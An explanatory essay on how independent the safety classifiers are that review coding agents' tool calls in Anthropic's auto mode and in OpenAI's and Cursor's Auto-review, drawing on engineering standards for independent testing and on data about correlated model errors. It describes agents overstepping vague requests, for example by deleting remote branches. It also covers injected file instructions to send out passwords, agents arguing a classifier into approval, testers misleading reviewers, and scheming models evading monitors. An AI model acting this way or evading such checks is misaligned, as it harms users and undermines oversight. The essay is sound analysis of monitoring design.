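# What "independent" can mean for a safety classifier that its own developer trains, runs and tests

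## What does a safety classifier do, and what could "independent" mean for it?

A safety classifier is a model, or a component of one, that judges whether an AI system should accept an input, give an output or carry out an action. Developers of AI agents now use such classifiers to check what their agents do. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending data to other machines. Each action it proposes, such as a shell command or a web request, is a tool call. The classifier examines the tool call before it runs and either allows or blocks it.

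Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case for the safety check that the company built for its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase. Some are local, stored on the programmer's own machine, and others are remote, stored on a server that a team may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some with a pattern and issued a command to delete them. A second model must then decide whether the command runs. Anthropic wants it blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

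The command is an ordinary one that programmers type every week, and the agent was neither under attack nor defying anyone. The danger is that the agent took the request to cover more than the user asked for, so the classifier has to judge whether the user consented to the command as well as the command itself. By default, the user makes that judgement by approving commands and file changes one at a time. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of these prompts and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Its auto mode has a model decide on approvals instead, and OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model in much the same role.

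### Two error rates and six jobs

A classifier can err by letting a dangerous tool call through or by blocking a harmless one. The share of dangerous calls it lets through is its false-negative rate, or miss rate, and the share of harmless calls it blocks is its false-positive rate. Recall is the share of dangerous calls it blocks, which equals one minus the miss rate.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls in a week, of which 40 are dangerous and 1,960 harmless. The classifier blocks 30 of the dangerous calls and 49 of the harmless ones. It misses 10 of the 40 dangerous calls, so its miss rate is 25 percent and its recall is 75 percent. Its false-positive rate is 49/1,960, or 2.5 percent. Overall it is right on 1,941 of the 2,000 calls, or 97 percent, but a classifier that allowed every call would be right on 98 percent. A reader needs both the miss rate and the false-positive rate, because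 a classifier can reduce the first to zero by blocking every call and the second to zero by blocking none.

The miss rate in this example is also based on very few cases. Suppose someone reviews the ten misses and decides that in five of them the user had, on a generous reading, agreed to the action. Those five calls now count as harmless, which leaves five misses among 35 dangerous calls, and the miss rate falls from 25 percent to 14 percent without any change to the classifier.

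Labelling the cases is one of six jobs that somebody has to do around a classifier:

- Training the model. The trainer settles which examples of danger the model learns from.
- Writing the rules. The written instructions might list remote deletions as forbidden, or leave them out.
- Running it. The operator picks the version in use and the tool calls that reach it.
- Labelling the test cases, with the effect just described.
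- Computing the score. The same week of invented data yields "97 percent accurate" and "misses a quarter of dangerous actions", and both are true.
- Publishing. The publisher chooses which scores appear, and when.

One company can do all six jobs, and Anthropic comes close with auto mode. The classifier runs on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and follows a fixed template that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also took test cases from its employees' sessions, generated others that attempted data theft, and calculated and published the scores. Users share one of the jobs, since they can edit the lists of what to trust, block and exempt.

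A classifier can be good even if its developer also trains, runs and tests it. Developers routinely test their own software, and they know it better than anyone. But an outsider who reads the resulting miss rate is relying on one company at every step. If that company makes a mistaken assumption about, say, what counts as consent, the mistake could enter both the rules and the labels, and the miss rate would still look fine.

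### Three things the word can mean

A company that calls its classifier separate or independent may mean that it built the classifier apart from the agent. The exact term for this is architectural separation, which means that the classifier makes its decision in a separate model call, on different inputs, with different weights or on a different machine. People who worry that the agent could persuade or tamper with the classifier want this kind of independence.

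The company may instead mean that the classifier fails on different cases from the agent. This is measured by error correlation, the degree to which two systems fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose an agent misjudges 10 tasks out of 100, and the classifier would also misjudge 10 of the same 100. If their errors are statistically independent, they will overlap on about one task, and the classifier will catch about nine of the agent's ten mistakes. If they overlap on eight, it will catch only two. The classifier's error rate is 10% in both situations, so that rate alone doesn't show how useful the classifier is as a second check.

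"Independent" may also refer to the testing, meaning that someone other than the developer tested the classifier and reported the results. This is evaluator independence, in which the tester is free from the developer in method, management and money. It bears on whether to believe the published results.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose first that a developer trains a classifier from scratch, gives it its own weights and runs it on a server that the agent cannot reach. However, both models learned from the same public discussions of code, in which "clean up the branches" usually includes the remote ones. When the agent issues the delete command, the classifier approves it. The classifier adds nothing in this kind of case, even though it is about as separate as engineering can make it. Only the developer has ever tested the pair.

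*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on assurance for software that agents write, recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson from long before language models. They found that versions of a program developed independently by people still failed in correlated ways. Because they tested programs rather than neural networks, their result can't be used to estimate how strongly a given agent and classifier agree in their errors, but it does show that we can't presume separate development is enough to make failures independent.

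A detector could fail on different cases from the agent even if the two aren't built separately. For example, a detector might read the agent's internal activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network) while the agent composes a tool call. This detector depends on the agent's weights, so it isn't separate from the agent. It might still flag the calls that the agent misjudges, if those calls leave a trace in the activations that doesn't show up in the agent's answer. Whether a particular detector does this would have to be tested.

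Anthropic makes a related argument that two kinds of check, which one company can run side by side, are complementary. A classifier that looks only at actions can stop a model that hides bad reasoning, provided the action itself breaks a rule. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can catch a model whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning does not. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how the checks are designed, and Anthropic reports no count of the cases that one check caught and the other missed.

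The remaining combination is a check that is independent only in that outsiders test it. For example, an agent might review its own tool calls, with the same model answering one more question in the same conversation before each command runs. Suppose an outside laboratory writes and pays for its own secret tests, and finds that the self-review misses half of the dangerous calls, mostly those the agent had already convinced itself to make. We could trust that figure, which would show that the self-review is unreliable.

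### What engineers require of an independent tester

Evaluator independence has a worked-out standard, called independent verification and validation, which comes from software whose failure can kill people. Verification checks whether software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its operational goals. For a safety classifier, verification would check whether it blocks what its rules list, and validation would check whether users who rely on it keep their branches. A classifier whose rules omit remote deletions could pass verification but fail validation.

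Two texts define what makes such work independent. The first is the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, in which a US National Research Council committee set out the terms for its review of Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s. The second is standard 1012 of IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The standard's 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), devotes an annex to the definition. Both texts distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence.

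Technical independence requires testers who have not worked on the software and who form their own understanding of the problem, without influence from the people who did. They should also use their own test tools. If that costs too much, they may share the developer's tools, but they must test them first, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software. A modern example of sharing a tool is an outside tester using the developer's own model to label test cases.

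This requirement links evaluator independence to error correlation. IEEE warns that testers inside the developer's organisation may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. Outside testers are useful partly because they should make different mistakes from the developers.

Managerial independence requires an organisation separate from those that develop the software and manage the programme to be responsible for testing. That organisation chooses which parts to test, which techniques to use, when to test, and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developers and to the management above them at the same time. IEEE adds that the testers must be able to submit results without prior approval from the development group. On that wording, a tester would lack managerial independence if its contract let the AI developer approve its findings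 before anyone else saw them, even if the developer placed no limits on the testing itself.

Financial independence requires that an organisation outside the development team control the testing budget. Otherwise the developer can divert the money when a deadline approaches, leaving the tests unfinished. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, so the committee counted it as managerially independent. But the committee held that the office was not financially independent, because part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle programme.

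The definition has lasted, as far as the public record shows. IEEE (2012) kept the annex that contains it, and the changes that ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists for the 2016 edition concern alignment with other standards. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, was published in August 2025 to replace the 2016 one. IEEE (2025) lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its keywords, alongside independent verification and validation. IEEE sells the text, and the public catalogue entries don't show whether the wording on independence has changed. NASA's *SWE-141*, in the agency's current software handbook, uses the same three kinds of independence, but also bars testers who belong to a company associated with the developer and rules out even a perceived conflict of interest.

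In *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, for software in the safety systems of nuclear power plants.

### Four ways to arrange the testing

Few projects meet all three requirements in full. The National Academies committee described four arrangements in common use.

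In the classical form, the testers have all three kinds of independence. They usually work for a contractor hired by the customer, or sometimes for the customer, and they report to a part of the customer's organisation that isn't directly involved in the development. The US Navy, for example, had one naval laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and another test it. The committee associated this form with software whose errors could cause deaths, mission failure or large financial losses.

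The modified form puts one organisation, the prime integrator, in charge of the whole system. The integrator hires one company to write the software and another to test it. The testers keep some technical and managerial independence because they belong to a different firm with its own contract, but not all of it, because the integrator directs and funds them and also directs the developers.

Internal testing stays within the developing company, but the testers report to a different level of management. The company saves time and money because the testers already know the system, but the customer loses true managerial and financial independence. The committee thought this form was especially prone to errors of omission because both teams share an environment and corporate culture. It also expected peer pressure to affect how promptly testers report bad news.

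In the embedded form, the testers work alongside the developers, use the same checklists, attend the same reviews and answer to the same managers. Strictly speaking, they have none of the three kinds of independence, so any independence in their work depends on their own diligence and integrity. The arrangement does let developers hear about problems quickly.

IEEE's 2004 edition grades the same four forms and adds a fifth, the integrated form, in which outside testers with their own management and funding work alongside the developers.

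| Form | Technical (IEEE) | Managerial (IEEE) | Financial (IEEE) | What remains (National Academies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous | all three kinds |
| Modified | rigorous | conditional | rigorous | some technical and managerial |
| Integrated | conditional | rigorous | rigorous | not among its four forms |
| Internal | conditional | conditional | conditional | some technical and managerial |
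| Embedded | minimal | minimal | minimal | strictly none |

The two texts disagree about whether the modified form is financially independent. IEEE rates it as fully independent because the integrator sets aside a separate budget for testing. The committee looked at who hands out the money and found that the same organisation funds both development and testing. An AI developer that hires an outside firm to test its classifier is in roughly this position, with the added difficulty that the developer is its own prime integrator. On IEEE's view, a protected budget would settle the financial question. The committee's view seems safer when the testing firm hopes for another contract next year, because the developer may decline to renew a budget even if nobody can touch it during the project.

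The Shuttle programme mixed two forms. Two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, tested under the modified form, while the companies that wrote the software also tested it internally. At IBM, the development and testing teams reported to different organisations within the company. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and the outside contractors examined other parts only when the programme identified them as urgent. The public could therefore have been told, correctly, that an outside firm checked the Shuttle's software, but not that the check centred on ascent and descent. This was among the committee's reasons for treating scope separately from independence. Someone who tested a safety classifier only on data theft, and never on vague requests to delete things, would leave the same kind of gap.

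Representatives of the US Air Force told the committee that the farther testers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. The committee reported this experience without measurements of its own, but it is plausible. The delay should matter more for classifiers than for flight software if developers revise models and prompts often, because a careful outside test may then describe a version that no longer runs. The integrated form is meant to get findings back faster, but it gives up some technical independence, since testers who attend the developers' reviews may pick up the developers' assumptions.

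The same Air Force officials also thought this separation was worth paying for. They said that independent testers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that the presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to take more care. NASA similarly reports that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station were discovered well into operations, despite the work of its best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives reveal more. Both are endorsing their own practice, and neither compares the results with projects that did not use it.

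Anthropic does not describe a separate test team for auto mode, so an outsider cannot tell whether its scoring is internal or embedded in the committee's sense. Moving up to the classical form would take more than the developer's goodwill, because that form depends on a customer with the power to commission a check. The Navy had a second laboratory, and NASA has its own verification facility and can write the requirement into a project from the start. A programmer who subscribes to a coding agent has no such facility or power, so somebody else would have to act as the customer. Paying for the check is then a separate problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that would evaluate AI systems, discusses three questions under financial independence: how to separate who pays from who evaluates, how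 to collect the funds, and how to distribute them.

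## How is the classifier kept apart from the agent it checks?

A classifier can be more or less architecturally separate from the agent it checks, and each degree of separation prevents some failures but not others. A developer can also separate some components and share others, for example by giving the classifier its own inputs but the same weights as the agent.

### From a second call to a second machine

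The smallest step towards separation is a separate call to the same model. The developer opens a fresh conversation, presents the proposed tool call and asks only whether it should run. The model then decides outside the conversation in which it was trying to finish the task. But the weights are the same, so if the agent misunderstood what a command does, the classifier probably will too. And if the developer copies the old conversation into the new call, the classifier also sees any misleading text it contained.

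Giving the classifier separate inputs prevents misleading text from swaying it, as long as those inputs leave the text out. Such text may come from the agent, as a justification for what it is about to do, or from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. However, the classifier may then miss a fact in the same text that would have shown the action to be harmful or harmless.

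Separate weights protect against faults that only one model has, such as a gap in its training. They don't help when both models have learned the same mistake, as in the earlier remote-branches example.

A coding agent runs commands on the user's computer, and those commands might be able to tamper with a classifier running there as an ordinary program. Running the classifier on the developer's servers prevents this, but doesn't improve its judgement. The classifier also still depends on software on the user's computer to send it the right tool calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that software follows settings files stored on the same computer. Anthropic therefore lists Claude Code's own configuration among its "protected paths". In auto mode, the agent's attempts to change those files normally go to the classifier, even if the user has written a rule that would allow them.

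### Which tool calls reach Anthropic's classifier

In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, a tool call takes one of three routes. Calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once, as do calls that the user has written a rule to allow. File edits inside the project directory also run without the classifier, because the user can review them afterwards through version control. All other calls go to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files outside the project.

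Many users set rules that allow all shell commands or all Python programs, to save themselves clicks. If those rules stayed in force, the classifier would never receive the commands most capable of damage. Claude Code therefore suspends these broad rules when auto mode starts and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that any list of rules to suspend will be incomplete.

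The classifier decides in two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Any call it allows then runs. If it flags a call, the same model gets the same input again, with a new closing instruction to reason carefully. This second stage is meant to clear harmless calls that the fast stage flagged. It can't catch a dangerous call that the fast stage allowed, because that call never reaches it, and it sometimes releases a dangerous call that the fast stage rightly flagged. Using two stages saves money and reduces interruptions, but the stages aren't two independent checks.

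Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a command by its real effect rather than its wording. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents. The user's request determines what the agent may do, and anything the agent adds on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it.

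### Why Anthropic removes the agent's words

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's other text and the tool results, which are the file contents, web pages and command output returned to the agent.

Anthropic removes the agent's text from the classifier's input because the agent could use it to persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removes the tool results because they can contain injected instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, but it can block the action simply because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

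Because of this separation, the classifier can't trace where the details in the agent's actions came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection.

Anthropic also compared several versions of the classifier's input. Adding back the agent's messages and the tool results lowered performance on its test set of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had asked. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because the input didn't include their requests. Anthropic chose to include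 user messages and tool calls.

This is limited evidence for stripping the inputs. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and its published results for overeager actions come from only 52 cases, so a few changed verdicts could explain the drop. It reports the effect of the messages and the tool results together, so it's unclear whether one of them alone would have helped. The cases also involve agents that overstepped while trying to be useful, so they don't test the argument about injection.

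Stripping protects only the classifier, since the agent still reads every file and web page it opens. Anthropic therefore runs a separate probe on tool results to warn the agent when one looks like an attack. An injected instruction succeeds only if it gets past the probe, takes over the agent and leads to a tool call that the classifier, in Anthropic's words, "independently judges" to be safe. "Independently" is accurate in a limited sense, because the classifier hasn't received the text that misled the agent.

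An agent can pass work to a subagent, another instance with its own conversation, where the agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. A task the agent thought up then looks like one the user requested. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's real messages. It then checks the subagent's actions as they come, and at the end it reviews the subagent's full record in case something the subagent read hijacked it partway through. If this last review finds a problem, the main agent gets a warning along with the subagent's results.

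When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Unattended runs have no user to ask, so Anthropic originally ended the process at that point. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code now blocks the action but lets the run continue. An unattended agent can therefore keep proposing actions after its twentieth denial, though those that need review must still pass the classifier.

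### Auto mode since August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that Anthropic gave the classifier more context, mainly in response to attacks devised by an outside firm. The added context covers the state of the code repository (the project's files and their version history), whether a repository is public, and where the agent may send secrets or confidential information. Sending data outside is also now a "hard deny", which the user can't override by giving permission in the conversation.

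Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the repository's status and shows the classifier whether there is any such work. This gives the classifier some information about the command's consequences that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Users can also have their own scripts attach notes to a tool result for the classifier.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the agent and the classifier both read CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. This is convenient because a rule such as "never force push" (never overwrite the shared version history) then binds the agent and guides the classifier, but a mistaken line in the file can also mislead both.

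The classifier's default model has changed too, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The classifier has sometimes been the same model as the agent, with the same weights but separate inputs, although Anthropic's documentation describes it as "a second model". Under the rules Anthropic published in September, Sonnet 4.6 checked Sonnet 4.6 sessions, and Sonnet 5 checked Sonnet 5 sessions unless Anthropic had configured another model. In November, Claude Code still fell back on the session's own model in most cases where Sonnet 5 was unavailable.

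In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic describes a server-side review that it has been extending to more kinds of session. In these sessions, Claude Code asks the server to check the agent's actions in the same requests that run the agent, and no longer sends separate requests to a classifier. If the server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. If the server doesn't review the session, Claude Code goes back to sending its own classifier requests.

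Anthropic doesn't name the model that runs the server's review. It now describes removing tool results only for "the classifier requests sent by Claude Code itself", a qualification that was absent in September. The server may well remove them too, but an outsider can't confirm this from the published description. In sessions where the agent and classifier share a model, their separation depends mostly on removing material from the classifier's input.

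### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but has no network access. Actions allowed in the sandbox run without review. Codex must request approval for anything else, and the Auto-review feature sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, calls this a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same.

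The reviewer handles requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach the network, edit files elsewhere, open a new website or use an external tool that requires approval. The user still decides whether Codex can operate other applications on the computer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

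OpenAI argues that the reviewer should be separate because the two agents have different jobs. OpenAI has optimised the main agent to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run. Keeping this decision in a separate call also makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve.

This is a good argument for separating the roles, and it also applies to auto mode. But it doesn't show how much a second call helps when the same model, or a closely related one, fills both roles. If training has given a model a general tendency to get tasks done, some of that tendency may remain under different instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report no experiment in which the agent reviewed its own requests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

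OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about inputs. Its reviewer receives the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks, though OpenAI says this is rare.

According to early development notes reproduced in Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, the reviewer ran in a read-only sandbox and didn't inherit the command rules that the user or project had set. If it timed out or returned an unreadable answer, the agent's action didn't run. The reviewer used GPT-5.4 where available and otherwise the agent's current model, so here too the two could have the same weights.

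At the end of April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. The current model is harder to establish. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that a change to Codex's code on 16 April replaced the name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review", and treats this as a move to a specialised model. But OpenAI was still naming GPT-5.4 Thinking two weeks later, so the new label may at first have referred to the old model. OpenAI did not name the model in its May documentation, and Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review. A developer could change the model behind such a label without visibly changing the public code.

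When the reviewer denies an action, the main agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

### A reviewer that can open the files

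Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also has a feature called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier is a small model that can read, search and list files in the user's workspace before deciding. In their example, a command to run a Python script looks the same whether the script is harmless or destructive, so the classifier needs to open the file.

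Cursor also runs the classifier in the same stream of requests as the agent. Gomes and McPeak wanted to avoid the delay of a separate service, which would have added a round trip before every reviewed tool call. The classifier and the agent could still have separate conversations, and Gomes and McPeak compare the design to a subagent. But Cursor gave up some separation for speed, and Anthropic's server-side review is similar in this respect.

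| | Auto mode, requests sent by Claude Code | OpenAI's Auto-review | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads, project edits and those that user rules settle | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tools that need approval | Actions that allowlists and sandboxing don't cover |
| Agent's messages | Removed | Visible updates included | Not specified |
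| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included | Not specified |
| Access to files | None of its own; Claude Code supplies some facts | Read-only checks, rarely used | Can read and search the workspace |
| Model | Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 | A small model, unnamed |

In these designs, a classifier that receives less is harder for the agent to persuade, but it also has less information about what the action will do. Suppose the agent issues a command in auto mode to delete a folder and refers to the folder by a variable, a name that stands for its location. If the location appeared only in earlier command output, the classifier doesn't have it. Anthropic therefore has auto mode block the deletion until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out in the command. This is safe, but it interrupts the user or makes the agent try again.

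Blocking an action isn't always practical when the classifier is missing a fact. For example, it may be acceptable to upload a confidential file to a private repository but not to a public one. The agent can run a command to find out which kind it is, but Anthropic explains that the classifier doesn't receive the command's output when Claude Code sends the request. The classifier has to rely on the repository's name and host, or on evidence in the messages and commands it does receive.

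OpenAI found that a model trained to review code caught more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. That reviewer was looking for defects in code, whereas a safety classifier also has to judge what the user agreed to. Anthropic's comparison, which favoured the shorter input, concerned that judgement, so both findings could be right. Who wrote the classifier's input probably matters more than how much input it receives. The repository check that Claude Code runs itself therefore looks like the best of these compromises, because it adds a relevant fact without giving the agent a chance to argue its case.

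### Actions that no classifier reviews

Some tool calls in auto mode skip the classifier, although Anthropic's August announcement says that auto mode "routes each tool call through a classifier". According to Anthropic's documentation, the exceptions are reads, most edits within the project, and commands that match the user's remaining allow rules. Anthropic acknowledges that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command through if the rule's author didn't foresee a particular option. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay. In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs, but not the individual tool calls inside it.

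Commands that skip the classifier can also be treated more strictly. In September, the classifier decided whether to allow commands that would delete a user's entire home directory. By November, Claude Code in the terminal asked the user by default, and denied the command if nobody answered within two minutes.

Codex leaves more unreviewed by design, since its reviewer handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. That is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains the damage, but users can weaken the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside it. OpenAI warns in its documentation that broad rules like this often remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to protect.

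When auto mode launched, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the agent lacked context about its environment. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even a clear instruction such as "don't push" can lapse, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop it when condensing a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

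OpenAI's testers sometimes managed to mislead Auto-review into approving commands that the user hadn't approved, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to give deterministic guarantees. They also say that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a request that looks innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

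## Do the classifier and the agent make the same mistakes?

A classifier makes an agent safer only when the agent is wrong and the classifier is right, so its value depends on how much their errors overlap.

A short formula makes this exact. Suppose an agent works on many tasks in which it could do something dangerous. The agent is the first layer of safety, since it ought to recognise the danger and do something else. In a share p of the tasks it fails and proposes the dangerous action. The classifier is the second layer, and if it saw the dangerous action in every task, it would also miss a share p. If the two layers fail independently, both fail in p × p, or p², of the tasks. If their failures have a correlation of r, the share of tasks in which both fail is

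p² + r·p(1−p)

The second term is the covariance between the two layers' misses. If each layer's record is a list with a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch, each list has a variance of p(1−p). When two variances are equal, the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, so the covariance is r·p(1−p). The joint miss rate exceeds p² by this amount.

With p = 10%, the formula gives:

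| Correlation r | Both layers miss | Share of the agent's misses that the classifier also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 1 the classifier is useless, even though it would still catch 90% of dangerous actions in general. In the earlier example, where the agent and the classifier shared eight of their ten mistakes, r is about 0.78.

Correlation matters more as the two layers get better. If each misses 1% of dangerous actions, independent layers would both miss one in 10,000, but at r = 0.5 they would both miss about 50 in 10,000. Lowering the correlation can also reduce joint misses more than improving the models does. If each layer misses 10% and r = 0.5, halving both miss rates lowers the joint rate from 5.5% to 2.6%, while cutting r to 0.1 without changing the miss rates lowers it to 1.9%.

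Neither Anthropic's account of auto mode nor OpenAI's of Auto-review gives a value for r, so the evidence has to come from other tasks.

### Programs written separately

The experiment on human programmers mentioned earlier concerned N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

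Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs.

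Some of the shared faults were ordinary gaps in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form. More than one programmer remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. About half the faults occurred in two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed together.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, a developer who thoroughly tests both an agent and a classifier could lower their miss rates while raising the correlation between their remaining failures.

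Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

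Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

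Using a different agent product made identical failures only a little less common. In 34 of 52 pairs of faulty programs from the same product (65%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different products (55%).

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and took the majority result, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, but the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. This suggests that voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but left the shared mistake about circles in place.

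### Language models that are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

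On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time, but the actual average was 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random errors would match 13% of the time, but the actual average was 42%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' deviations from human ratings. A shared company added 0.021 to that correlation, but the increase was not statistically significant.

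On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company on how often models gave the same wrong answer. When a model was one standard deviation more accurate than average, its agreement with another model on the questions that both missed was about 5.5 percentage points higher. Accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In one case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The fact that a classifier comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that its mistakes will differ from the agent's.

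These percentages can't be used as values of r, because the formula depends on how often the failures coincide. The percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed. A classifier that only allows or blocks can be wrong about a given action in just one way.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for models acting as judges, which pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, had an average error correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges, and 0.60 on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety. So on the closest available task to a safety classifier's, models from rival companies fall slightly above the middle row of the table.

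Part of this correlation could come from faulty labels. If the reference answer is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly count as failing together. This is a concern on the safety pairs, where the three judges matched the reference only 71% of the time.

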